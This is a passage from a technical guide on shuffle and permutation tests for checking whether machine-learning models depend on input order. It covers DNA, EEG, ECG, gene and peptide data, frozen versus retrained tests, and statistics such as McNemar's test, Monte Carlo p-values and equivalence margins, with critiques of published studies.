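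A shuffle that preserves exact counts for the whole sequence can still change its local composition. If one half of a sequence is rich in C and G, a global shuffle may spread these letters across both halves. To keep the composition of each region, the tool *BiasAway* can instead shuffle within a sliding window, by default 100 letters wide and moving 50 letters at a time.

### Block shuffles and surrogates for signals over time

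In signals, neighbouring readings usually resemble each other, so a plain shuffle turns a smooth curve into noise. A *block shuffle* avoids this by cutting the recording into consecutive blocks and shuffling the blocks, while keeping the order of readings inside each one.

The blocks should be short compared with the cue under test. In *Cross-Cohort Spectral—Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, Zare (2026) examined whether pretrained EEG models retain slow correlations in the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm, over 2 to about 24 seconds. One check shuffled the models' representations of successive four-second stretches. This disrupts the correlations over most of that range, but anything a model encodes within one stretch survives. Zare also warns that the shuffle breaks up gradual drift, clusters of artifacts and the continuity between neighbouring stretches.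 A fall in the score would show that order mattered, but not that the slow correlations were the reason.

*Phase randomisation* protects a different property. Apart from a constant, a recording of N evenly spaced readings is a sum of waves,

x(t) = Σ Aₖ cos(2πkt/N + φₖ)

where k is the number of cycles in the recording, the amplitude Aₖ is the strength of the wave, and the phase φₖ determines where its peaks fall. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) gives the recipe: split the recording into waves with a Fourier transform, add a random angle to each phase, and put the waves back together. The result is a *phase-randomised surrogate*. It has the same amplitudes as the original, and therefore the same power spectrum (the strength of the signal at each frequency). It also has the same autocorrelation, which measures how closely the readings resemble those a fixed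 time earlier.

The surrogate loses the alignment between the waves. A sharp spike, such as a heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), exists because many waves peak together, so it disappears when their phases become random. The surrogate also loses the direction of time. A recording and its reverse have the same power spectrum, so surrogates of a rising heart rate fall as often as they rise. A model that relies on the rise should score lower on the surrogates, while one that relies only on the strength of certain rhythms may score the same.

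Phase randomisation changes the readings themselves, so it is not strictly an order shuffle. The *iterative amplitude-adjusted* version, IAAFT, comes closer. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) explains that IAAFT alternates between restoring the original power spectrum and replacing each reading with the original reading of the same rank. If it stops after a replacement, the surrogate contains exactly the original readings in a new order, with approximately the original spectrum. The paper also found that IAAFT surrogates can retain relations between the phases, which may lead a test to miss real structure.

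All these Fourier methods treat the recording as one cycle of an endlessly repeating signal. If the recording ends at a very different level from where it began, the repetition introduces a jump that isn't in the data. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* therefore recommends trimming the recording so that its beginning and end roughly match, which usually removes only a few readings.

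With several channels, the tester must also decide whether to randomise them together. In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026) studied a model that reconstructs the signal at one electrode from the signals at others. They repeated the whole analysis, including the training, on surrogate data. For scalp EEG, reconstruction quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.908 to 0.160 with block shuffling, 0.124 with shuffled phases and 0.184 with IAAFT. They take the block-shuffling result as evidence that longer-range temporal order contributes to the reconstruction.

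The experiment does not support that conclusion. The procedure shuffled the blocks separately at each electrode, so readings from the same moment no longer lined up. The model predicts each reading only from the other electrodes' readings at the same instant. Shuffling the blocks in the same way at every electrode would have given it the same examples in another order, and essentially the same score. The fall in score must therefore come from the broken alignment between electrodes.

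For phase randomisation, adding the same random angles at every electrode solves this problem. If two electrodes have phases φ and ψ for some wave, adding θ to both leaves the difference φ − ψ unchanged, so the relations between electrodes survive, as Schreiber and Schmitz point out. This works only if the angles are added to the original phases. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) uses shared random angles to test fine-tuned EEG models, but its formula replaces the original phases with them. Every electrode then has the same phase at each frequency, and the delays between electrodes vanish. The formula preserves each electrode's power spectrum, as intended, but a model could do worse because it relied on the delays, even if it made no use of the temporal patterns the test is meant to probe.

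The reverse intervention keeps the phases and changes the amplitudes. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) flattened the broad background of the power spectrum. The balanced accuracy of EEGNet, a small network that distinguished wakefulness from sleep, fell from 0.939 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. Phase randomisation would have left this background intact, so it could not have exposed the network's reliance on it.

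Bindra and Panwar also ran a *sham*, which transforms the signal into waves and back without deliberately changing anything. Nearly all the models were unaffected, but the score of the pretrained model BENDR fell from 0.781 to chance. Without the sham, BENDR would have appeared to rely on the spectral background far more than the six other pretrained models, whose scores fell by 0.057 to 0.110. The equivalent for an order shuffle is to run the inputs through the shuffling code with every element left in its place. If the predictions change, the code is altering something other than the order.

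### Choosing the mildest shuffle that removes the cue

The tester should use the mildest shuffle that removes the suspected cue. If the order is arbitrary, any part of it could be the cue, so the tester should shuffle it completely and leave the rest of the input unchanged. A partial shuffle can miss a model's reliance on the order. In USPTO-50k, for example, swapping the number 1 with a random atom's number would expose a model that always picks atom 1, but would rarely affect a model that had learned to pick atom 2.

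A meaningful order contains many cues, and a complete shuffle removes them all. To test a suspected cue, the tester should first define it as something that can be calculated, such as the number of GATTACAs in a sequence or the decline in heart rate over a night. The tester should then list the possible shuffles from mildest to most destructive, apply each to some inputs, and recalculate the cue. The tester should use the mildest shuffle that brings the cue down to its chance level, after checking in the same trial run that it preserved the intended properties and changed most of the inputs.

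A milder shuffle that leaves the cue in place is a useful comparison. If a model's score falls when the tester shuffles DNA while preserving its letter pairs, but not when the tester shuffles whole 100-letter blocks, the model probably uses patterns longer than two letters that mostly fit inside a block. To test one candidate, such as GATTACA, the tester can shuffle the seven letters inside each copy, leave the rest of the sequence alone, and compare the result with shuffling equally many seven-letter stretches elsewhere. If the score falls much further when the copies of GATTACA are shuffled, the model relies on that pattern.

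## Should the model be retrained on shuffled inputs?

A tester can shuffle only the test inputs given to a finished model. This *frozen test* measures how much the model depends on the order. In a *retrained test*, the tester also shuffles the training inputs, trains a new model on them, and compares it with one trained on intact inputs. This measures how much a model can learn without the order.

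Frozen and retrained tests can give very different results. The model that always picks the first of ten items fell from 75% to 10% in a frozen test. Suppose its developers train a new model of the same design on shuffled records. Picking the first item no longer works, so the new model learns to use the content. It recognises the relevant item in 60% of records and guesses in the rest, which gives a score of 64%. The retrained test shows a fall of only 11 points, although the model in use relies only on order. The smaller fall reflects the dataset and the architecture, since the records contain enough content for a score of 64% and this kind of model can learn to use it.

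A frozen test can also overstate a model's dependence on order. Suppose a model averages a patient's heart rates over a night, but first discards any reading that differs from the previous one by more than ten beats per minute, because such a jump usually means a loose sensor. Intact recordings rarely contain these jumps, so the order of the readings rarely affects the prediction. Shuffling creates many jumps, so the model discards good readings and its score falls because the shuffled recordings are out-of-distribution. A model retrained on shuffled recordings would learn to keep all the readings, and its score would not fall.

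Write A for the score of a model trained and tested on intact inputs, B for the same model's score on shuffled inputs, and C for the score of a model trained and tested on shuffled inputs. Then

frozen fall = A − B

retrained fall = A − C

and C − B is the part of the frozen fall that retraining recovers. C should not be much lower than B, because the new training run could in principle arrive at the original model again. If it is, the training probably went badly.

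If the order is arbitrary and shuffling lowers the frozen model's score a lot but the retrained model's score only a little, the original model relies on order when it shouldn't, but the retrained model may be a good replacement. If both scores fall a lot, much of the original score came from the layout, and no model of this kind is likely to do as well where the layout is uninformative. If the order is meaningful, a large fall for the frozen model and a small one for the retrained model show that the original model responds to the order but that a model can do almost as well on this dataset without it. Large falls for both suggest that the order contains information that this architecture can't get from composition.

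### Fixed and fresh permutations

The tester also has to decide whether to rearrange every example in the same way. With a *fixed permutation*, the tester draws one rearrangement and applies it to all training and test examples, so the seventh element might always move to second place. With *fresh permutations*, the tester draws a new random rearrangement for each example.

A fixed permutation destroys no information, because anyone who knows it can undo it. For some architectures it makes no difference at all after retraining. A fully connected layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If P is the matrix that reorders the input, then

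(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx

so the layer can produce the same outputs from the reordered input by reordering its weights to match. Training finds the reordered weights as easily as it would have found the original ones.

Convolutional and recurrent networks work best when neighbouring elements are related, and a fixed permutation separates the neighbours. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) applied one rearrangement of the pixels to all training and test images. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, while a fully connected network reached 59.3% on both versions. The rearrangement removed no information, so the fall of 31.6 points shows only how poorly the rearranged photographs suited the convolutional network. A version whose filters covered more widely spaced pixels reached 62% on them.

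Retraining is essential here. If the weights are frozen, the model cannot adapt to a fixed permutation, which is as new to the model as any other.

Fresh permutations remove all positional information and leave only the input's composition. They suit inputs whose elements are recognisable in any position, such as words or DNA letters. In many tables, however, only the position identifies an element. In a row of gene measurements, for example, only the column shows which gene a number belongs to. Fresh permutations would remove this information along with the order, so the new model would have to predict a patient's survival from unlabelled numbers. For such data, the tester should use a fixed permutation or attach a gene label to each number that moves with it.

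### Gene order in cancer prediction

In *Multi-task adaptive deep sparse canonical correlation analysis for multi-omics cancer survival prediction*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether the order of genes matters. They predicted patients' survival from each gene's activity and its DNA methylation, a chemical marking that helps regulate genes. They selected between 260 and 1,003 genes for each type of cancer, listed them by position on the chromosomes, and gave the list to a recurrent network that reads it in both directions. In each of ten cross-validation folds, they shuffled the genes 20 times and retrained the recurrent network after each shuffle with the same settings.

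The score was the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk. It fell by 2.8% for breast cancer, 3.9% for kidney cancer and 5.4% for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Wang and colleagues conclude that chromosomal order contributes meaningful structure, and link the large fall in glioma to stronger dependencies between the regulation of neighbouring genes.

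The chromosomal order is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about any individual patient and can't be a shortcut in the way that atom numbering was in USPTO-50k. If each random order applied to all patients alike, as the description suggests, the retrained networks received the same information as the original. The drops in performance therefore show that the chromosomal order suits this architecture better than a random one.

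The reason may still be biological, since a recurrent network can combine nearby genes more easily than distant ones, and neighbouring genes often change together. But the test doesn't identify methylation or any other mechanism as the cause. Tumours often gain or lose whole stretches of a chromosome, which changes the activity of many neighbouring genes. In some gliomas, the joint loss of one arm of chromosome 1 and one arm of chromosome 19 is associated with longer survival, and a network might detect this loss more easily if the genes of each arm are close together in the input. An arrangement that placed correlated genes side by side, regardless of chromosome, might do just as well, and retraining on one would help show whether the chromosomes matter.

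Wang and colleagues also trained DeepSurv, a feed-forward network that makes no use of gene order, on the same genes. It scored 4.1% lower than the ordered recurrent network for breast cancer, 3.0% lower for kidney cancer and 4.7% lower for glioma. The recurrent network performed about as well as DeepSurv when the genes were in random order, and better when they were in chromosomal order. This suggests that chromosomal order improves performance, and that the recurrent network's lower scores on shuffled genes are not merely a penalty for using such a network on a random list.

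The penalty was visible in an earlier study, *Transfer learning with convolutional neural networks for cancer survival prediction* (López-García, Jerez and colleagues, 2020). The study turned gene activity into images, placing genes with related functions close together so that a convolutional network could use them. The network predicted whether a patient's lung cancer would progress within 230 days. Its score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient whose cancer progressed than to a random one whose cancer did not.

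| Network and layout | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, genes grouped by function | 0.7326 |
| Convolutional, genes sorted by mean activity | 0.6998 |
| Convolutional, genes in random order | 0.6996 |
| Fully connected, no image | 0.7094 |

With a random layout, the convolutional network did worse than the fully connected one. Almost a third of its fall of 0.033 therefore came from using a convolutional network on an unsuitable layout, and the rest was the loss of a real advantage over the fully connected network. The layout sorted by mean activity is a useful control because it shows that not every systematic arrangement helps. However, the functional images repeated many genes, with 7,509 genes filling 17,723 places. Unless the other layouts repeated the same genes equally often, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arrangement.

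Shuffling the inputs without retraining would have been useless in both studies, because the trained network would have received one gene's value in place of another's.

### Frozen and retrained results side by side

The order of the letters in DNA is meaningful and differs between examples. Civale and colleagues shuffled DNA while preserving every six-letter subsequence, and measured how much of the drop in score remained after retraining. They used *foundation models*, which are trained on large collections of genomes before being applied to a particular task. Each model turned a DNA sequence into a vector of numbers, and a logistic regression, used as a *probe*, predicted the label from that vector. The 57 classification datasets covered tasks such as recognising promoters, enhancers and splice sites.

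The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Civale and colleagues shuffled each dataset three times for three of the five models in their study, and averaged the results before comparing datasets.

| Model | Mean fall, frozen probe | Mean fall, retrained probe | Part of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 | 45% |
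| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 | 52% |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 46% |

Retraining the probe recovered about half of the drop for every model. Anyone who saw only the frozen results would have thought order mattered about twice as much for these predictions.

Even the retrained results may overstate what a model loses without the original order, because only the probe was retrained on shuffled DNA, while the foundation models had been trained on intact genomes. A foundation model trained on shuffled genomes from the start might extract more from them. Testing this would take a lot of compute, since NTv3's original training used about 9 trillion DNA letters.

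After retraining, NTv3 still did worse on 53 of the 57 datasets. The median fall was 0.039, half the mean, so a minority of datasets with large falls raised the mean considerably. NTv3 also tended to lose more on the datasets where it had the greatest advantage over a simple count of six-letter subsequences. This is evidence that NTv3 gets useful information from longer patterns.

Sensitivity to order isn't always useful. HyenaDNA's score fell by 0.030 after retraining, yet adding its vectors to the six-letter counts lowered a separate classifier's mean score by 0.016. Adding NTv3's vectors raised it by 0.072. DNABERT-2's score barely fell after the shuffle, and its vectors gave worse predictions than the six-letter counts on 44 datasets. Because the order is meaningful, this small fall suggests that the model makes little use of longer patterns in these tasks.

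An earlier benchmark retrained an entire network. Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues (2024), in *EBES*, compared models that classify sequences of events, such as card payments or hospital measurements, and ran three experiments:

1. They shuffled the events in the test inputs of trained models, leaving the last event in place because some models rely on the state they reach at the end.
2. They gave the test events random timestamps in ascending order, and tested two models designed to use time.
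3. They removed the timestamps and trained a recurrent network, the GRU, from scratch, once on intact sequences and once on shuffled ones.

The retrained test required removing the timestamps. In the frozen test, each event kept its timestamp when it moved, so the input still contained the original order. A network retrained on such inputs could have learned to put the events back in order, and its score might have stayed the same even if order was essential. Before retraining, a tester should therefore check whether the elements contain clues to their original positions.

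These are the GRU's results on five of the ten datasets, as changes relative to its original score:

| Dataset | Frozen, shuffled | Retrained without timestamps, intact | Retrained without timestamps, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | −46.88% | +0.04% | −1.28% |
| Electrical devices | −69.46% | 0.00% | −16.00% |
| Hospital mortality (MIMIC-III) | −4.24% | −0.27% | −1.25% |
| Simulated pendulum | −76.09% | −59.43% | −63.87% |
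| Age group, from card payments | −1.15% | −0.44% | +0.62% |

The spoken digits show most clearly why the two tests need separate conclusions. The frozen test showed that the original GRU relied heavily on the order of the sounds. Recognising these digits doesn't require that order, though, because a GRU trained without it was almost as accurate. That accuracy doesn't mean the original GRU ignored the order. For the electrical devices, retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy, but a loss of 16% remained, so the order contained information that the GRU couldn't replace.

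The middle column shows that most of the 63.87% loss on the pendulum, a simulated dataset designed to require timing, came from removing the timestamps. Shuffling added only about 4 points. Without the intact-order comparison, a reader could have attributed the whole loss to shuffling.

On the card payments, the score rose slightly after retraining on shuffled sequences. Osin and colleagues suggest that shuffling may act as data augmentation, creating varied copies of the training examples that help a model generalise. Random timestamps also had little effect on real data. The two models designed to use time lost less than 1% of their score on each of the seven real event datasets, but more than half on the pendulum.

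### Shuffling only the training inputs

Some experiments shuffle the training inputs but test the new model on intact ones. Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech (2026), in *Molecular fingerprints are strong models for peptide function prediction*, did this with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Their main model predicts a peptide's properties from a molecular fingerprint, which counts small groups of neighbouring atoms. Even when they completely shuffled the amino acids in every training sequence, the score fell by at most about 4%. They take this as further evidence that these properties depend mainly on local structure.

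The order of amino acids in a peptide matters, so a nearly unchanged score could be a warning about the model, but here the fingerprint's design explains much of the result. The fingerprint describes each atom using only the atoms within two bonds of it, so shuffling the amino acids mostly changes the fragments where two of them join. Adamczyk and colleagues demonstrate this limit with a task that requires finding three lysines or three arginines in a row. The fingerprint model reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.270, according to the supplement to their preprint, *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction* (2025). ESM2, a protein language model that can use the order, reached 0.993 after fine-tuning.

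The supplement also compares shuffling the training sequences alone with shuffling both the training and the test sequences. It does so for the fingerprint model, for a model that counts single amino acids and neighbouring pairs, and for a classifier that uses ESM2's representations. The results differ strongly between two of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Intact | Only training shuffled | Training and test shuffled |
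|---|---|---|---|
| PeptideReactor, fingerprint | 79.39 | 77.60 | 78.96 |
| PeptideReactor, amino acid counts | 80.09 | 65.18 | 76.11 |
| PeptideReactor, ESM2 | 76.88 | 59.38 | 73.53 |
| XUAMP, fingerprint | 75.01 | 73.41 | 73.35 |
| XUAMP, amino acid counts | 74.25 | 71.63 | 71.67 |
| XUAMP, ESM2 | 77.10 | 71.25 | 70.61 |

(PeptideReactor's score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and XUAMP's is the AUC. Both are in percent.)

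On PeptideReactor, a collection of 50 datasets, ESM2 lost 17.50 points when only the training sequences were shuffled, but 3.35 points when the test sequences were shuffled too. Most of the larger loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test inputs, as the preprint also suggests. The fingerprint model's largest loss on any benchmark likewise shrank from 3.94 to 2.22 points when both sets were shuffled. Shuffling both sets is therefore the better test of what a model can learn without the order.

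On XUAMP, a benchmark for antimicrobial peptides, matching the two sets didn't help ESM2. It lost about 6 points either way and went from the best of the three models to the worst. This suggests that order matters for some peptide predictions, although part of the loss may have occurred because ESM2 had learned from intact proteins and was not retrained. There is stronger evidence that local structure matters, because the fingerprint model did better than both ESM2 and the amino acid counts in five of seven comparisons on intact sequences.

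### Variation between training runs

Retraining adds random variation that testing a frozen model avoids. Each run starts from different random weights, so scores may differ even on the same data. Osin and colleagues trained the GRU 20 times on the intact recordings of electrical devices, varying both the starting weights and the examples held back for validation. Its accuracy averaged 74.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A single shuffled run that scored two points lower would therefore be weak evidence that the order mattered.

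The order of the training examples can also matter, separately from the order of the elements within each example. *Same Model, Better Performance* (Greco and Rawlik, 2025) studied a benchmark that trains small prediction networks on the outputs of unchanged DNA models. The benchmark stored most of its training sequences in genome order and shuffled them only partly during training. How well it shuffled them depended on settings that users often choose to suit their computers.

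Thorough mixing in advance, which left the DNA sequences intact, raised HyenaDNA's AUC for predicting methylation from 0.868 to 0.900. It also changed the ranking of the models, as DNABERT-2 led ResNet-LM by 0.893 to 0.890 before the mixing but trailed it by 0.910 to 0.919 afterwards. These differences are about as large as some of the drops in the gene and peptide studies, so a careless change in the training procedure could be mistaken for an effect of shuffling the inputs.

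Testers should therefore retrain the intact model as well, instead of comparing against an old score. They should train both versions several times, using the same seeds and order of examples for each pair of runs. Both versions should also get the same amount of tuning, because settings that work well for intact inputs may be poor for shuffled ones. Osin and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for the original sequences, so some of the remaining drops in performance might have been smaller if they had tuned the shuffled version separately.

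## How large a change counts as evidence?

Scores vary a little with the choice of test cases, the random shuffle and the training run. A tester therefore needs to know whether a change exceeds this variation, and then whether it is large enough to matter.

### Three measures of change

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases, first with the intact order and then after one shuffle:

| | Right after shuffling | Wrong after shuffling |
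|---|---|---|
| Right on intact input | 790 | 60 |
| Wrong on intact input | 20 | 130 |

The score falls by 4 points, from 85% to 81%. The answer changes in 80 of 1,000 cases, a change rate of 8%. With more than two possible answers, the change rate could be higher, because one wrong answer could replace another.

The fall in accuracy depends on the difference between 60 and 20, and the change rate depends on their sum, so a model can change many answers and keep its score. BioReason, for example, kept an accuracy of 0.847 on shuffled DNA, although Fang and colleagues found that 7.0% of its answers changed. Other edits can have the same effect. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added distracting statements to logic problems, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

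If the order is arbitrary, all 80 changes count against the model, including the 20 corrections, because a patient's result shouldn't depend on the file layout. If the order is meaningful, the tester expects predictions to change, and the fall in score shows how much the order helped.

A model can give the same wrong answer in every order, so the logic study also counts the problems that a model solves in both versions. In the table, 92% of the answers stay the same, but only 79% are right both times.

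Shuffling can change a model's predicted probabilities without changing its answers. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, for example, the answer is still "yes". The average should use the size of each change, ignoring its direction, because rises and falls otherwise cancel out. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) saw this cancellation in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*. When they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for ten language models, the average probability of the correct answer hardly depended on which orders they used.

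Some models also give different answers to the same input. For these, the tester should run the unshuffled inputs twice and use the share of answers that change between the two runs as a baseline.

### Comparing the same cases before and after

*McNemar's test* checks whether a fall in score could be due to the choice of test cases. It uses only the cases whose correctness changed. If shuffling were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, the 80 changes would split like 80 coin tosses, with about 40 on each side. Write w for the number of answers that become wrong and r for the number that become right. The test statistic is

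(w − r)² / (w + r) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value above 20 less than once in 100,000 times. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes the test as especially relevant for comparing two classifiers on the same dataset. Here the two classifiers are the same model, run once on intact inputs and once on shuffled inputs.

A confidence interval is more useful than the statistic because it shows how large the fall might be. For n cases, an approximate 95% interval is

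(w − r)/n ± 1.96 × √(w + r − (w − r)²/n) / n

which gives 4 ± 1.7 points, or 2.3 to 5.7. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 cases would ignore the pairing and give an interval of 0.7 to 7.3, almost twice as wide.

The same fall in score is weaker evidence that shuffling lowers the score when more answers change. If 260 answers became wrong and 220 became right, the score would still fall by 4 points, but the statistic would be only 3.3 and the interval would run from −0.3 to 8.3. If the order is arbitrary, this less significant result would indicate a more serious problem, because the layout would affect 48% of the answers.

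When few answers change, the version of the McNemar test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The condition appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The standard test gives p = 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070. The *mid-p* version, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039.

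Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. At a nominal 5% level, the mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The standard version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The exact version was so strict that its rate never exceeded 3.7%, which makes it likely to miss real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, or the standard one if small violations are acceptable.

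### Comparing the intact order with random shuffles

McNemar's test compares the intact order with a single shuffle. A *Monte Carlo p-value* instead shows how the intact order ranks among many. The tester scores m random shuffles of the same inputs and counts the number b that do at least as well as the intact order. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both b and m. If the intact order has no special effect on the model, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that at most b shuffles match or beat it is therefore (1 + b)/(1 + m).

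Many programs report b/m instead, which can be zero and raises too many false alarms. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/m gives a false alarm 9.5% of the time (2/21). Phipson and Smyth also describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had an effect, b/m would be exactly zero for about 30 of them, and no correction for multiple testing could remove these false findings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that counting the intact order as one of the shuffles also fixes b/m.

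The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 19 shuffles it can't go below 1/20, or 0.05, and with 150 it can't go below 1/151, or about 0.0066, even if shuffling ruins the model's performance.

The formula also requires *exchangeability*, which means that if the hypothesis under test is true, any of the orders is equally likely to have been the original. This is plausible for a patient's lesions if software lists them at random, but not for a night of heart rates, because shuffling makes the recording jagged. The p-value could then be small just because the model handles jagged recordings badly.

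If a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, a single prediction that changes after shuffling is enough to show, without a p-value, that the model isn't permutation invariant.

A small p-value does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose a model scores 85% on intact inputs and between 84.8% and 84.9% on each of 999 shuffles. The p-value is 0.001, and it would be the same if every shuffle lowered the score to 10%.

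A small p-value also doesn't identify a cause. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, used walking patterns to distinguish healthy people from patients with three neurological diseases. Their model's AUC of 0.832 was higher than the AUC from any of 1,000 label shuffles, giving a p-value of 0.001. But a model that used only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index reached 0.812. The p-value made chance an unlikely explanation, but the walking patterns may still have mostly reflected these traits.

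### An EEG study that reports no significance

Zare used the same formula on EEG data but chose not to treat the result as a p-value. Zare looked for slow correlations in the alpha rhythm by using a small convolutional network to estimate their strength from each pretrained model's representations of successive stretches of a recording. Zare then compared the network's score on the stretches in their true order with its scores on 150 shuffles of the stretches within each recording.

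The score was R², the share of the variation between people that the network's estimates explained. For each shuffle, Zare averaged R² over four configurations with different starting weights and divisions of the data, so repeated runs of one shuffle were not counted as separate shuffles.

The model CBraMod scored 0.074 higher with the true order than with the shuffles when the network trained on batches of 128 examples, and few shuffles matched the true order. For BIOT, the difference was −0.004 with batches of 128 and +0.036 with batches of 32. In a follow-up with twelve configurations, the true order helped CBraMod in 10 with the larger batches and in all 12 with the smaller ones. It helped BIOT in only 4 with the larger batches and 8 with the smaller ones.

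Zare warns that (1 + b)/151 is a calibrated p-value only if the stretches of a recording are exchangeable, which they are not. Neighbouring stretches are correlated, the signal's properties change over time, and a stretch's position can matter. Any of these could explain why the true order scores higher, as could the drift and clustered artifacts that shuffling breaks up. Zare therefore uses the fraction only to describe where the intact score falls among the shuffled ones, not to judge significance.

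The study also does not correct for multiple testing, because doing so requires valid p-values and a list of tests fixed in advance. Zare had arrived at the reported tests gradually, through repeated comparisons, corrected reruns, changes of batch size and a permutation scheme later withdrawn. A correction based only on the reported tests would have ignored these earlier attempts.

Conclusions from this kind of test can be fragile, as an earlier version of the paper shows. It compared true and shuffled sequences over five training seeds, reported a difference of 0.008 for CBraMod (p = 0.84) and 0.029 for BIOT (p = 0.049), and concluded that CBraMod's result did not depend on order. In the revision, which also changed how the slow correlations were measured, CBraMod benefited from order more consistently than BIOT did.

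### Counting independent cases

Repeated shuffles of one dataset are not independent datasets. Let V be the variance between cases in the average effect of shuffling, and let S be the variance between shuffles of the same case. With n independent cases and m shuffles of each, the standard error of the average fall is

√((V + S/m) / n)

Adding shuffles shrinks only the term that contains S. If V and S are both 0.04, 1,000 cases give a standard error of 0.89 points with one shuffle and 0.63 points with 1,000 shuffles. With 4,000 cases and one shuffle, the standard error would be 0.45 points.

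Civale and colleagues averaged the results from their three shuffles of each DNA dataset, so they had 57 values per model rather than 171. With retraining, the falls for NTv3 and DNABERT-2 differed by 0.066 (95% confidence interval 0.044 to 0.090).

Medical recordings raise the same problem, because researchers often cut them into many short windows. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example were windows from ten patients. The 60 windows that became wrong might all belong to one patient and the 20 that became right to another. The model would then have done worse on one patient, better on one and the same on the other eight. McNemar's statistic would still be 20, but it would be meaningless because the test assumes independent cases.

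The tester should therefore calculate the change for each patient and use patients as the unit of analysis. The study of walking patterns followed this rule. It had 13,440 usable strides but only 63 people, and it notes that overlapping windows add correlated samples rather than independent subjects. It calculated confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which involved drawing 63 people at random with replacement, recalculating the result and repeating this 2,000 times. In a shuffling test, each person's intact and shuffled results should stay together in every draw.

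### Claiming that nothing changed

A change that isn't significant may still be large. Suppose a test has only 100 cases, and shuffling makes 6 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. The score falls by 4 points, as before, but McNemar's statistic is only 2 and the 95% interval for the fall runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. The data are compatible with no fall and with a fall of 9 points.

To claim that the score did not change, the tester needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure tests separately whether the score fell by less than the margin and whether it rose by less than the margin. With a 5% error rate for each test, both pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. If 210 of 10,000 answers become wrong and 190 become right, the interval for the drop in score runs from −0.1 to 0.5 points,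 which is within a margin of 1 point.

The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results. In the original example with 1,000 cases, the 90% interval runs from 2.5 to 5.5 points. After seeing this, a tester who wanted to call the model robust could choose a margin of 6 points and declare a highly significant fall negligible. Zare acknowledges a similar problem with the reference line at R² = 0.10 in the EEG study. Zare adopted it after the original results were known and so doesn't use it to decide anything.

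The right margin depends on whether the order is arbitrary or meaningful. For an arbitrary order, the margin should reflect the harm that a dependence on layout could do. The share of answers that change also needs its own limit. In the test with 10,000 cases, the score was equivalent but 4% of the answers changed, which may be too many for a medical diagnosis. For a meaningful order, an unchanged score counts against the model, so the margin should be small compared with what a good model gains from the order. If other models gain 5 points from it, a drop reliably below 1 point after shuffling suggests that this model makes little use of it.

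An equivalent score after shuffling is also uninformative if the model was already failing. In the earlier version of Zare's study, BENDR's R² was −0.15 with both the true and the shuffled order, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Shuffling could hardly have revealed whether BENDR's representations contained useful order.

### Label purity

In *ExBEHRT*, an early example of measuring stability for each patient, Rupp, Peter and Pattipaka (2023) tested a model that predicts outcomes from hospital records. They considered the order of entries within a visit arbitrary, so they shuffled the diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests within each visit, 50 times for each of 50 patients. They defined a patient's *label purity* as the share of shuffles that produced the more common prediction. For example, if 45 of the 50 shuffles produce the prediction "will die within six months",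 the purity is 0.90.

| Task | Mean label purity | AUC on intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 6 months of a cancer diagnosis | 0.982 | 0.715 |
| Death within 12 months of a cancer diagnosis | 0.988 | 0.743 |
| Readmission within 30 days of heart failure | 0.991 | 0.567 |

Rupp and colleagues conclude that the model is very robust to the order within visits. The results are encouraging, but the mean can hide a few unstable patients. A mean purity of 0.98 could result if every patient's prediction changed in one shuffle out of 50, or if 48 out of 50 patients had stable predictions and the other two had predictions that changed in half the shuffles.

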